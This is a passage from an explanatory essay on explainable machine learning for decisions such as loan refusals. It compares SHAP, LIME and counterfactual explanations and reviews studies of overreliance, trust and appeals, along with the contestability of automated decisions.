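The two values add up to −5, the difference between the applicant's score of 40 and the average of 45. The order in which the facts are learned matters because of the −20JM term, which also caused the problem with LIME. Learning about the missed payment first lowers the expected score by 10 points, but learning about it after the job lowers it by 15, so SHAP gives the missed payment the average, −12.5.

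Lundberg and Lee prove that among explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have three properties. The numbers add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features. LIME, with its usual settings, can violate the first and third.

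This theorem is the main reason to prefer SHAP, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the answer is unique only after somebody has chosen v, that is, decided what it means not to know a feature. We used the average over the whole population. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reports that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed comparing a refused applicant with an approved one instead. In our example, the approved applicant has a job, no missed payment and a score of 70. The same formula then gives the job 0 and the missed payment −30. Both sets of numbers are correct Shapley values, but the first explains why the refused applicant scored 5 points below average, and the second why they scored 30 points below the approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues think the second comparison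 suits a loan refusal better, preferably with a reference applicant who only just qualified.

Another choice is how to handle related features. The two features in our example are independent, but in reality few people without an income have a new mortgage. Many SHAP programs ignore such relationships to make the calculation manageable, so they average over combinations of features that few real applicants have. They also have to estimate the result from a sample, because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature.

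### Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the outcome

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes a way to explain a prediction without dividing up the score. A counterfactual explanation gives the actual values of certain features and a specific change to them that, with everything else the same, would have led the model to return a different result. Ideally, this is the smallest such change. In the paper's example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000.

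For our applicant, the only change that works is removing the missed payment, which raises the score to 70. Someone with a missed payment and no job scores 30, and someone with neither a missed payment nor a job scores 40.

A larger model requires a search. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit the data. To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues keep those numbers fixed and adjust the applicant. If x is the applicant, f(x′) is the output for an altered applicant x′, and y′ is the output we want, the search minimises

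λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises outputs that are far from the target, and the second penalises altered applicants who are far from the real one. The program repeats the search, increasing λ each time, until the output is close enough to the target. Starting from different random points can produce several counterfactuals for one person.

The explanation then depends on how the distance d is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict students' first-year law school grades from their race, previous grade average and entrance exam score. Then they searched for changes that would give each student an average predicted result. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. When the researchers counted one grade point and one exam point as equally large, the search produced a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends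 at about 4. After they adjusted the distance for how widely each feature varies, it produced a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

They recommend measuring distance by dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, then adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few features and are therefore easier to understand.

In the same experiment, the search changed Black students' race to white, which revealed that the network used race. But the same network's explanations for white students left race unchanged. So a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that race affected the prediction, but we can't conclude that race had no effect just because a counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

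Rudin objects that the smallest change in the data may not be the easiest for the person to make. Paying off £1,000 of debt may be easy for one applicant and impossible for another, and the bank's database may not contain the information needed to tell them apart. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals to choose from. This makes it more likely that one will be useful as recourse, but it doesn't show that a counterfactual can also help someone challenge a refusal.

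For the same applicant and the same model, the methods give these results:

| Method | Steady job | Missed payment | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, closer copies weighted more | +14 | −26 | Altered copies of the applicant |
| SHAP, population average | +7.5 | −12.5 | Average score of 45 |
| SHAP, approved applicant | 0 | −30 | Approved applicant's score of 70 |
| Counterfactual | No change | Remove it | Score rises from 40 to 70 |

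Each row is calculated correctly, but an applicant who received only one of them, without the last column, could easily misunderstand it. For example, they could take −12.5 to mean that removing the missed payment would add 12.5 points, bringing their score to 52.5. They would be right only by luck that removing it is enough to get the loan.

### What can the applicant work out from an explanation?

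If the applicant does not know the bank's formula, and receives only the average score of 45, their own score of 40 and the SHAP values of +7.5 and −12.5, they cannot tell whether they would have got the loan without the missed payment. A second model could give 90 points to people with neither a job nor a missed payment, 45 to people with only a job, 5 to people with only a missed payment, and 40 to people with both. It would have the same average and give the applicant the same score and SHAP values. But under this model, the applicant would have scored 45 without the missed payment, and the bank would still have refused the loan.

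The SHAP values rule out some models. In every model consistent with them, people with a job and no missed payment score exactly 40 points more than people with a missed payment and no job, though this difference isn't what the applicant most wanted to know.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this kind of reasoning into a general test. The test starts with all the models that the applicant thinks the bank might be using. Learning the prediction eliminates every model that would have given the applicant a different score, and learning the explanation may eliminate more. Each remaining model would also give a set of scores to a random sample of other people. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples, there is some chance that it rules out a set of scores that was possible given the prediction alone. If it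 never does, the applicant learns nothing more from it about how the model treats other cases.

This requirement is easy to meet. A bank that "explained" each score by repeating it would rightly fail, but an explanation can pass by revealing something about a tiny group of very similar people. The researchers say an explanation must be informative to be useful, but that being informative is not enough.

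They prove that four popular kinds of explanation, including gradients and anchors, fail the test if the model could be arbitrarily complicated. A gradient measures how steeply the score rises or falls as each feature changes slightly from the applicant's value. An anchor is a rule, such as "income below £20,000 and a recent missed payment", together with the percentage of people satisfying the rule who get the same decision as the applicant.

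| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative if the applicant also knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All smooth models, even with a limit on steepness | Both the slope and how fast it changes have limits |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | The tree is shallow |
| Anchor | Decision trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | The tree is shallow, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | Smooth models and decision trees of any depth | The tree is shallow, or no closer counterfactual exists |

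The proofs share an idea that is easiest to see with gradients. Adding a tiny ripple to any smooth model right where the applicant is can give the slope at that point any value, while leaving practically everybody else's scores unchanged. So if the bank's model might contain such ripples, we can't infer anything about anyone else from the slope at one point. Preventing this requires limiting how quickly the slope can change as well as how steep it can be, because a very small ripple can still change the slope within a limit on steepness.

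SHAP can be manipulated even though it takes account of a much larger range of cases. Apart from the model's overall average, an applicant's SHAP values depend only on people, real or imaginary, who share at least one exact value with the applicant. If features are continuous, such as income measured to any number of decimal places, a random person almost never shares one. A deep enough decision tree can single out those rare matches and treat them differently, producing any SHAP values the bank likes without changing its predictions for everyone else. A shallow tree has too few branches to do this. The bank's toy model is also too simple, since its features are yes/no questions and any two people often share an answer.

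A counterfactual shows how the model would treat one other person, who is exactly like the applicant except for the stated changes. But an applicant who waits until a missed payment is no longer recent will also be older by then, and may have a different income and different debts. The counterfactual guarantees nothing about how the model would treat this slightly different person, unless the applicant knows that small differences have small effects. The bank could provide this assurance by reporting the score at the counterfactual and a limit on how steeply the score can change. Alternatively, it could guarantee that no closer counterfactual exists, so the applicant would know that everyone closer to them than the counterfactual is also refused. In practice, the programs that search for counterfactuals do not provide this guarantee.

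Collecting more explanations does not help either. Günther and colleagues prove that if one explanation is uninformative in these settings, any finite number of them is too (for anchors, as long as the rules do not overlap). If a thousand applicants pooled their SHAP values, they would be no better off, because a complicated enough model could contain a thousand ripples. These results assume that the bank is honest and that its software calculates everything perfectly.

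The theorems concern what a person can rule out with certainty, and most people would be satisfied with less. An applicant who thinks a bank's model is very unlikely to have a ripple exactly where their own data falls could reasonably treat a gradient as evidence. But they would then be relying on a belief about the model that the explanation did not supply, and with a very large model they may have no good grounds for it. Günther and colleagues leave this kind of reasoning to future research. The theorems also cover only data in tables, so they do not apply to the reasons that language models write for their own answers.

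### Same decisions, different explanations

Even a faithful explanation describes only the model that the bank happened to choose. Suppose the bank had used the simpler formula

score = 45 + 20J − 20M

It would have approved the same people, because only those with a job and no missed payment reach 50. But the SHAP values for our applicant would have been +10 and −10 instead of +7.5 and −12.5, so the job and the missed payment would have looked equally important.

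Thackshanaramana tested how often this happens by training five models on each of 24 datasets. Four of the models used decision trees and one was a logistic regression. On average, all five predicted the same outcome for about 68 per cent of the test cases, and Thackshanaramana compared their SHAP values only for those cases. In 35.4 per cent of the 93,510 comparisons, two models ranked the features in substantially different orders (a correlation below 0.5). The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. For defendants whom both types of model classified as high-risk, XGBoost's explanations gave the most weight to prior convictions, and the logistic regression's gave the most to age.

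"The same prediction" here means only the same yes or no. One model might score a defendant as slightly risky and another as extremely risky, so we would expect their explanations to differ. Thackshanaramana argues that the gap between types of model persists even with unlimited data if features interact, as jobs and missed payments do in the bank's original formula, because a logistic regression cannot represent the interaction. Explanations also disagreed substantially in about a third of cases when both models were neural networks, which Thackshanaramana suspects came from random differences in training. The gap between types of model was much smaller with LIME than with SHAP, so some of the disagreement may be specific to SHAP.

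Both explanations of a defendant's risk can be accurate about their own models, so the difference between them is not evidence that SHAP is unfaithful. But neither explains why people reoffend, and neither is the only possible account of a decision that several equally good models would have made. Thackshanaramana recommends comparing explanations from several models before giving one to the person affected, and sending cases with poor agreement to a human reviewer. A bank would need to train more than one model to do this.

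A test that showed which explanation of a model was most faithful would be useful. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, ran LIME, SHAP and a third method on 32 datasets and measured their faithfulness separately from their robustness and simplicity. But there are many measures of faithfulness, and Shanklin and colleagues show that they can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

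In one example, a lender refuses a borrower who has four problems. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to the borrower's risk, but only when they occur together. A late payment adds 3 points by itself, and frequent applications for credit add 2.5. Whether the late payment or the heavy use of credit better explains the refusal depends on the measure used. One measure is how far the risk falls when the named problem is removed. By this measure, heavy use of credit is the better explanation, because removing it lowers the risk by 4 points, while removing the late payment lowers it by only 3. Another measure is how much risk remains when only the named problem is kept. By this measure, the late payment is better, because it adds 3 points on its own, while heavy use of credit adds nothing without a short history.

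Shapley values divide the 4 points equally between the two problems that occur together, giving 2 to each. If the bank names the two problems with the highest values, these will be the late payment and the frequent applications. Yet correcting the figure for credit use would help the borrower more than correcting either of those. The borrower would have no reason to check that figure, even if it was wrong.

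Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. People have to decide what an explanation claims before they can measure whether it is accurate. "The late payment was enough to raise your risk" and "your risk would have been much lower without the heavy use of credit" can both be true. A bank that reports a good faithfulness score therefore also needs to state what kind of claim its explanations make. This flexibility also lets a company manipulate its models or explanation software so that the explanations hide what it does not want people to see.

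### Debugging, and explanations with guarantees

Günther and colleagues accept post-hoc explanations as a helpful rule of thumb for exploring data and finding faults in software, where an occasional misleading result may do little harm. Even Rudin makes a similar concession when discussing a neural network that analysed X-rays. The network had learned to look for the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of X-ray machine and not the patient's condition. Rudin writes that a readable model, or "even an explainable model", would have exposed this.

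Developers can accept weaker explanations because they can test them. If LIME suggests that a model relies on the word "Posting", they can delete the word from the messages and run the model again. If the predictions do not change, the explanation has wasted only a few minutes of their time. A loan applicant usually has no access to the model and has to accept the explanation without testing it.

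For applicants, the more promising response is to add a guarantee. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) describes explanations that are rules without exceptions. The model is translated into mathematical constraints, and a program then searches for a case that satisfies the rule but gets a different prediction. If the program proves that there is no such case, the rule is correct. For the bank's model, one such rule is that everybody with a recent missed payment is refused, whether or not they have a job. This rule is an anchor without exceptions, so it is informative by Günther and colleagues' test even if the model is an arbitrarily deep decision tree.

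These rules have often been too narrow to be very useful. A rule that covers only 56-year-old patients who are exactly 180 centimetres tall is correct but is little help to a doctor. Rocha Filho and colleagues widen the rules to cover ranges, such as ages from 50 to 60 and heights from 175 to 185 centimetres. On twelve datasets, the better of their two methods covered up to 72.6 per cent more cases than the other, and took about 56 per cent more computing time. They tested the approach on neural networks and linear models. A rule has to be proved for every case it covers, which becomes harder as models grow.

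A bank could also tell applicants how deep its decision tree is or how steeply its scores can change. But this only helps if the statement is true of the model the bank uses. Applicants cannot check that, so someone with access to the model has to check it for them.

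## Do explanations lead people to trust the right predictions?

A loan officer who sees a score of 40 and an explanation of it has to decide whether to follow the score. A good explanation should make the officer more willing to follow the score if it is right and less willing if it is wrong. An explanation that makes officers follow every score more closely fails this test, even if they find it helpful and say they trust the model more.

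To measure overreliance, researchers need cases where they know the right answer and the model gets it wrong. For yes-or-no decisions, they can count how often people agree with the model's wrong answers, with and without an explanation. They need both figures because some people would have made the same mistake without the explanation.

When the answer is a number, people can also move part of the way towards the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured this with the "weight of advice":

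|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here m is the model's prediction, u₁ is the person's estimate before seeing it, and u₂ is their estimate afterwards. If the loan officer first gives the applicant 60 points, then sees the model's prediction of 40 and changes the score to 45, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. A high weight is good if the model is right and a sign of overreliance if it is wrong.

Average accuracy can hide overreliance. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 applicants, and officers follow it 70 per cent of the time, whether or not it is right. They make 56 correct decisions by following it and 6 by overriding it, or 62 in total. If an explanation raises the rate at which they follow it to 80 per cent, regardless of whether it is right, those numbers become 64 and 4, or 68 in total. Accuracy rises by 6 points, although the officers catch fewer of the model's mistakes. In general, if a model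 is right in a share p of yes/no cases, and the rate at which people follow it rises by d whether or not it is right, accuracy changes by (2p − 1)d. So any message that makes people follow a model more often will look helpful if the model is right more than half the time, even if the message contains no information.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that much of the earlier evidence for explanations came from models that were far better than people at the task. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, the model alone 87 per cent, and people with the model's help 74.6 per cent, so the participants would have done better by always accepting the model's answer.

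### An unfair model and a lot of accurate information

A model can be right about most people and still discriminate severely against one group. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) deliberately built such a model from the records of 20,000 people who took the American bar exam between 1991 and 1997. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass, regardless of grades, class rank or anything else in the data.

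The model's accuracy is 93.7 per cent, but predicting that everyone will pass would have been right more often, because 94.8 per cent of the candidates passed. The two rules disagree only about Black men, all of whom the model predicts will fail. The 1.1-point gap therefore means that for every 1,000 candidates in the data, 11 more Black men passed than failed.

The researchers showed 83 people eight candidates and the model's predictions, and asked whether each candidate would pass. Of these people, 28 saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction, and some background about the model, including that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed it. Another 27 also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. The remaining 28 saw all this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates. All the information was accurate, but none of it revealed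 that the model used only race and gender. For example, the profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results rather than what the model would have predicted, which helped to hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

People who saw the most information agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent in the other groups. They also followed it 89.3 per cent of the time when it was wrong, compared with 75.3 per cent. In the group with the least information, 12 of the 28 participants reported a problem with how the model treated race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. That group rated the model's racial fairness 3.9 out of 7, while both of the others rated it 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups. Nobody worked out what the model was doing, and one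 participant wrote that it "has no racial or gender bias".

This was a small experiment, and the researchers chose the information to mislead. They left out measures of feature importance, which would have directly shown the role of race and gender, so we can't conclude that an honest feature attribution would have failed too. But a company that wanted people to trust a discriminatory model could do it without lying, by overwhelming them with accurate charts. Correll and colleagues call such charts "trust junk", a term borrowed from earlier work on data visualisation.

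### Earlier experiments

Psychologists had already found that people respond to reasons that contain no information. In one experiment, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had only a few copies to make, 60 per cent agreed if given no reason, 94 per cent if told the researcher was in a rush, and 93 per cent if the reason was "because I have to make copies".

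Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested how empty explanations affect trust in a diet app. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and it recommended a salad for lunch. Four of the ten people given real explanations chose the salad, as did four of the ten given empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". None of the ten given no explanation chose it. The two groups given explanations also reported similar trust. With only ten people in each group, this is weak evidence. The salad was also not clearly a mistake, since the mother was willing to eat it if it made enough difference to her diet.

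Other experiments suggest that bad explanations can make people trust a model less. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated the accuracy of an image classifier when its explanations made little sense to them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants tended to trust their own intuition, and fewer of them followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. So an empty explanation may not persuade people, especially on a subject where they already have opinions. But an explanation that makes people distrust an accurate model because it looks odd also fails to lead them to trust the right predictions.

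Being able to see how a model works doesn't necessarily lead people to trust the right predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 1,250 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a formula that used either two features or eight. Some people could see the formula, and others saw only its predictions, which were the same either way. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what it would predict, but they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature formula without seeing it.

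The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the United States as a whole. The researchers think the numbers on the screen distracted people from the strange apartment.

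This complicates Rudin's case for readable models but does not refute it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had designed the strange apartment by reading the formula themselves and noticing how much bathrooms raised its predicted price. Rudin's engineers found errors in their data in a similar way. Both groups were looking for faults, whereas the participants were pricing one apartment after another for a flat fee of $2.50. A busy loan officer may be more like the participants.

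Bansal and colleagues wanted to give explanations a better chance, so they chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good and could correct each other's mistakes. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from law school admission tests. Participants earned bonuses for accuracy, and on the review tasks, always agreeing with the AI was not enough to earn one.

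On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. When people saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, they were right 89 per cent of the time. When the words that LIME identified as most influential were also highlighted, they were right 88 per cent of the time, which was not a significant change. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

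For the logic questions, one of the researchers prepared a short argument supporting each answer, including the wrong ones, because no software could write good explanations at the time. Competent arguments for wrong answers persuaded some people, so better-written explanations are not necessarily safer.

Experts may be harder to mislead. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this between April 2022 and January 2023 with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of them saw a model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. The clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to McKnight's Senior Living, two of the cases came without AI predictions,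 to measure how accurate the clinicians were by themselves.

Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 per cent over the baseline when they used an ordinary model with explanations. The explanations account for at most part of that gain, since it also includes the effect of the model's predictions. With a systematically biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 per cent, and explanations did not reverse the loss, even though this was when clinicians most needed them.

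Another medical experiment measured the effect of an AI's explanations separately from the effect of its predictions. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 per cent accuracy by themselves and 87.7 per cent with the AI's predictions. When they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the AI, their accuracy was 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further improvement.

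### What newer studies have found

People might have failed to catch mistakes in these experiments because the explanations did not reveal them. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) used explanations that did. They asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk, using the applicants' CVs and an algorithm's scores. Three scores were accurate and three were 40 per cent too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five qualifications had affected each score. The charts for the inaccurate scores were wrong too. For instance, one counted an applicant's above-average final grade and fluent English against them.

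Anyone who compared the chart with the CV could have seen that something was wrong. But participants with charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than participants without them, while the charts made little difference to how closely people followed accurate scores. Participants with charts also felt they understood the algorithm better (3.04 on a five-point scale, against 2.58). The researchers collected the data in 2022 and had not planned this comparison as their main test, so it deserves some caution. On average, participants still moved further from the wrong scores (27 points) than from the accurate ones (15 points).

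Prose explanations written by language models have had similar results so far. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased appropriate reliance, the overall rate at which people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. The gain was 2.1 percentage points when participants saw one combined recommendation and 3.8 when they saw the separate recommendations behind it. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The improvement came from following right advice more often, as it did for the loan officers in the calculation above. Showing people the separate recommendations, which seems more transparent, measurably reduced how often they overrode wrong advice.

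Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues reported in 2026 that people caught 16.2 per cent of an AI's mistakes when it explained itself fluently, and 37.5 per cent when it gave only the probability that its answer was right. The first version of the paper called this a "persuasion paradox", according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). A revision in August kept the percentages but reported that the differences between the four kinds of help tested narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers now conclude that "no single support strategy is universally effective".

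In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used an AI's explanations more tended to trust the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence more tended to trust it less. These are only correlations, and the one for explanations is weak. Reading the evidence may make people sceptical, or sceptical people may be more likely to read it.

Some of the more optimistic research doesn't test whether explanations lead people to trust the right predictions. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked 166 people to compare explanations of why a review might be fake. Plain-language explanations did better than highlighted words on understandability, satisfaction, perceived trust and persuasiveness. These qualities are useful when the prediction is correct, but a persuasive explanation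 of a wrong prediction can mislead people. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* measured accuracy, but included only cases where the AI's advice was correct, so anyone who followed the advice blindly would have got a perfect score.

### If people appeal less, is that a success?

Explanations also affect the people subject to a decision. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked in general, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation.

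On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says that explanations show people that the court respects their need to understand decisions about them.

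This could reasonably be called a success, because appeals are slow and expensive, and someone who loses a case fairly is better off understanding why than feeling dismissed by a machine. But if the ruling is wrong, the court finds out through an appeal. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* identifies two benefits of letting people contest a decision, which are that it helps correct errors and that it respects their dignity. An explanation that makes people feel respected but discourages justified appeals would serve their dignity, at least on the surface, while leaving more errors uncorrected.

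Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases and 100 of the rulings are mistaken. A good explanation would make the 900 people with correct rulings less likely to appeal and the 100 with mistaken rulings more likely to. The average intention to appeal would still fall, just as it would if the explanation made everyone equally less likely to appeal. The published figures don't show which of these happened.

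A general account of how an AI works gives people very little information about whether it got their own case right, but it reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an account of the recommendation itself. This makes the worrying possibility more plausible, because most of the effect seems not to depend on people examining the reasons in their own case. Participants were reacting to an imaginary ruling, and even with an explanation they still leaned slightly towards appealing on average. Real litigants, who have lawyers and more to lose, might react differently. But until somebody repeats the experiment with rulings that are clearly right and clearly wrong, a fall in appeals is not evidence that the explanations worked.

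Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, showed people invented cases such as a refused loan or a frozen bank account. The style of explanation affected how just a decision seemed mainly when participants saw several styles and could compare them. An applicant who gets one letter from the bank cannot make that comparison. The researchers also warn against choosing the style that makes decisions seem most just, since it might work by exploiting people's cognitive biases.

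### When explanations help

Explanations have helped people catch mistakes on some tasks. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment with book reviews, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did 5 per cent better when the AI was wrong than people who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes in this task were on reviews that people found easy. The researchers suggest that participants noticed these obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less, though they do not rule out other causes.

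This fits SmarterArticles' reading of the newer evidence that explanations help or hurt depending on whether people can check them. A loan officer can look up in a minute whether a payment was missed, but not whether a missed payment should lower a score by 30 points, because that depends on thousands of past borrowers. So even a good explanation is more likely to help the officer catch a false record than a bad rule. Participants in Hunsicker and colleagues' study could have checked the charts against the CVs, but they still followed the wrong scores more closely, so people also need a reason to check.

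Bansal and colleagues tried to make people less likely to agree with an AI when it was unsure. They explained only the AI's preferred answer when its confidence was high, and added the case for the alternative when its confidence was low. This worked, but people's overall accuracy did not improve, because doubting the AI's answer was not enough for them to find the right one.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the model's answer. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 1,000 people to price all the apartments themselves before introducing the formula. This time, people who could see the formula were no worse at correcting its mistakes than people who could not. In a fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning made people correct the formula's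 mistakes more, and again the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

In both experiments, the change stopped a visible formula from doing harm but did not make it helpful. The warning helped more than the visible formula did, and a bank could add such warnings to an opaque model by training a second model to recognise unusual applicants. Making people guess first may also become less effective with practice. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues piloted a version in which people priced each apartment just before seeing the formula's answer, those with the short visible formula made first guesses that were already closer to its predictions. They had probably learned how much a bathroom added to the predicted price.

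## Can a person use an explanation to overturn a decision?

Someone who appeals against a refusal has to point to something that may have gone wrong, and many explanations serve other purposes. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish between explanations for justification, recourse and contestability. A bank may need to justify using its model at all, which concerns everyone the model scores. The bank must show that the model is reliable, using evidence that experts gather by validating and auditing it. An individual applicant is more likely to want recourse, which helps them get a better decision next time, or contestability, which Huang and Grote define as information a person can use to demand that the bank revoke a decision.

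Recourse assumes that the refusal was right. "Wait until the missed payment is no longer recent" is sensible advice only if the applicant really missed a payment. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes seeking recourse from contesting the refusal. Someone seeking recourse accepts that they would have defaulted and wants to become a person who gets the loan and repays it, while someone contesting the refusal says that they would have repaid the loan. The bank has less reason to help someone contest a refusal, since it could lose money or its customers' trust by admitting a mistake.

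Even recourse requires more than a counterfactual explanation. An applicant who is told "You would have got the loan with £5,000 more in savings" knows what has to be different but not how to bring it about. Features also affect one another, so someone who takes a better-paid job to build up savings may lose points for having only just started it. Huang and Grote report a proposal to model these effects and recommend the easiest action that would work, which may not be the one that changes the data least.

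Many people get neither kind of help. When researchers applied for hourly jobs in the United States for Upturn's *Essential Work*, employers gave them little feedback, even about what the selection procedures were for.

Huang and Grote distinguish evidence good enough to make the bank review a refusal from evidence good enough to overturn it. They adopt the lower standard, so a person contesting a refusal has to show only a serious possibility of error.

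### Features people can change, and features that should not count

A rejection usually has many counterfactuals. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have got the job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. The first counterfactual gives him useful advice. He cannot change his race, but the second gives him a strong reason to demand that the employer withdraw the rejection. The features that should not affect a decision tend to be ones that people cannot easily change, so a program that searches for achievable changes will miss the counterfactuals that would support a complaint. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even if some other change would have been smaller.

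An employer with many counterfactuals to choose from can pick one that hides discrimination. It could truthfully tell Kenji only that he would have been hired with another year of experience, and he might spend a year getting it without suspecting discrimination. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this "explanation hacking". They propose that decision-makers give the explanation that best shows why they made their decision. Huang and Grote think this proposal is too weak. Lack of experience may have been the main reason for the rejection, but Kenji still has a complaint if the employer would have hired a white applicant with the same record.

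Checking each forbidden feature separately is not enough either. Suppose a model adds points only for white men. A Black woman would gain nothing if she were white, or if she were a man, but she would get the interview if she were both. With n forbidden features, each a yes/no question, the number of combinations to check is

2ⁿ − 1

which is 3 for two features, 7 for three and 1,023 for ten. Huang and Grote conclude that contestability can be expensive even though a single counterfactual is cheap. With ten features, the expense probably does not lie in the computing, because a program can rescore one application a thousand times fairly quickly. It is harder to make the employer report every result that changes the outcome, and to help the applicant understand them.

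The forbidden feature may also be missing from the model, as it was for Kyle Behm, the applicant with bipolar disorder whom every employer rejected. According to *Are workplace personality tests fair?*, a Wall Street Journal report, he applied to seven companies, including the supermarket chain Kroger, whose test asked applicants whether they agreed with statements like "You are always cheerful". A Kroger employee told him that his "red" score indicated he might ignore customers if he felt upset or angry. He had not told Kroger about his diagnosis, so nobody could have changed it in the data to see whether his score changed.

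Behm needed the counterfactual that a better test score would have got him an interview. Huang and Grote point out that without it, he could not say that the test was why he didn't get the job. But he also had to show that his illness had lowered his score but did not matter for the work. Behm had held similar jobs without problems, and his references could have confirmed this. Another applicant might receive the same counterfactual and have no such references.

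Behm's father filed discrimination charges with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency, although Huang and Grote describe the case as a lawsuit. ABA Journal's *Do job personality tests discriminate?* also reports the charges. The commission added the complaints against Kroger and the pet shop chain PetSmart to an investigation it had already begun. Kroger later dropped many of the questions that had troubled the Behms. An employee's tip was therefore enough to trigger a review, although it contained much less information than a typical software-generated explanation.

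### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues set aside discrimination and ask when a decision is wrong by the decision-maker's own standards. They distinguish three decisions about the same person:

- The normatively correct decision is to approve the applicant if they would in fact repay.
- The epistemically correct decision is to approve if p(x) > τ.
- The actual decision is to approve if p̂(x̃) > τ.

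Here x stands for the applicant's true features and x̃ for the features in the bank's records. The true probability that someone with features x repays is p(x), the model's estimate is p̂, and τ is the lowest probability the bank accepts.

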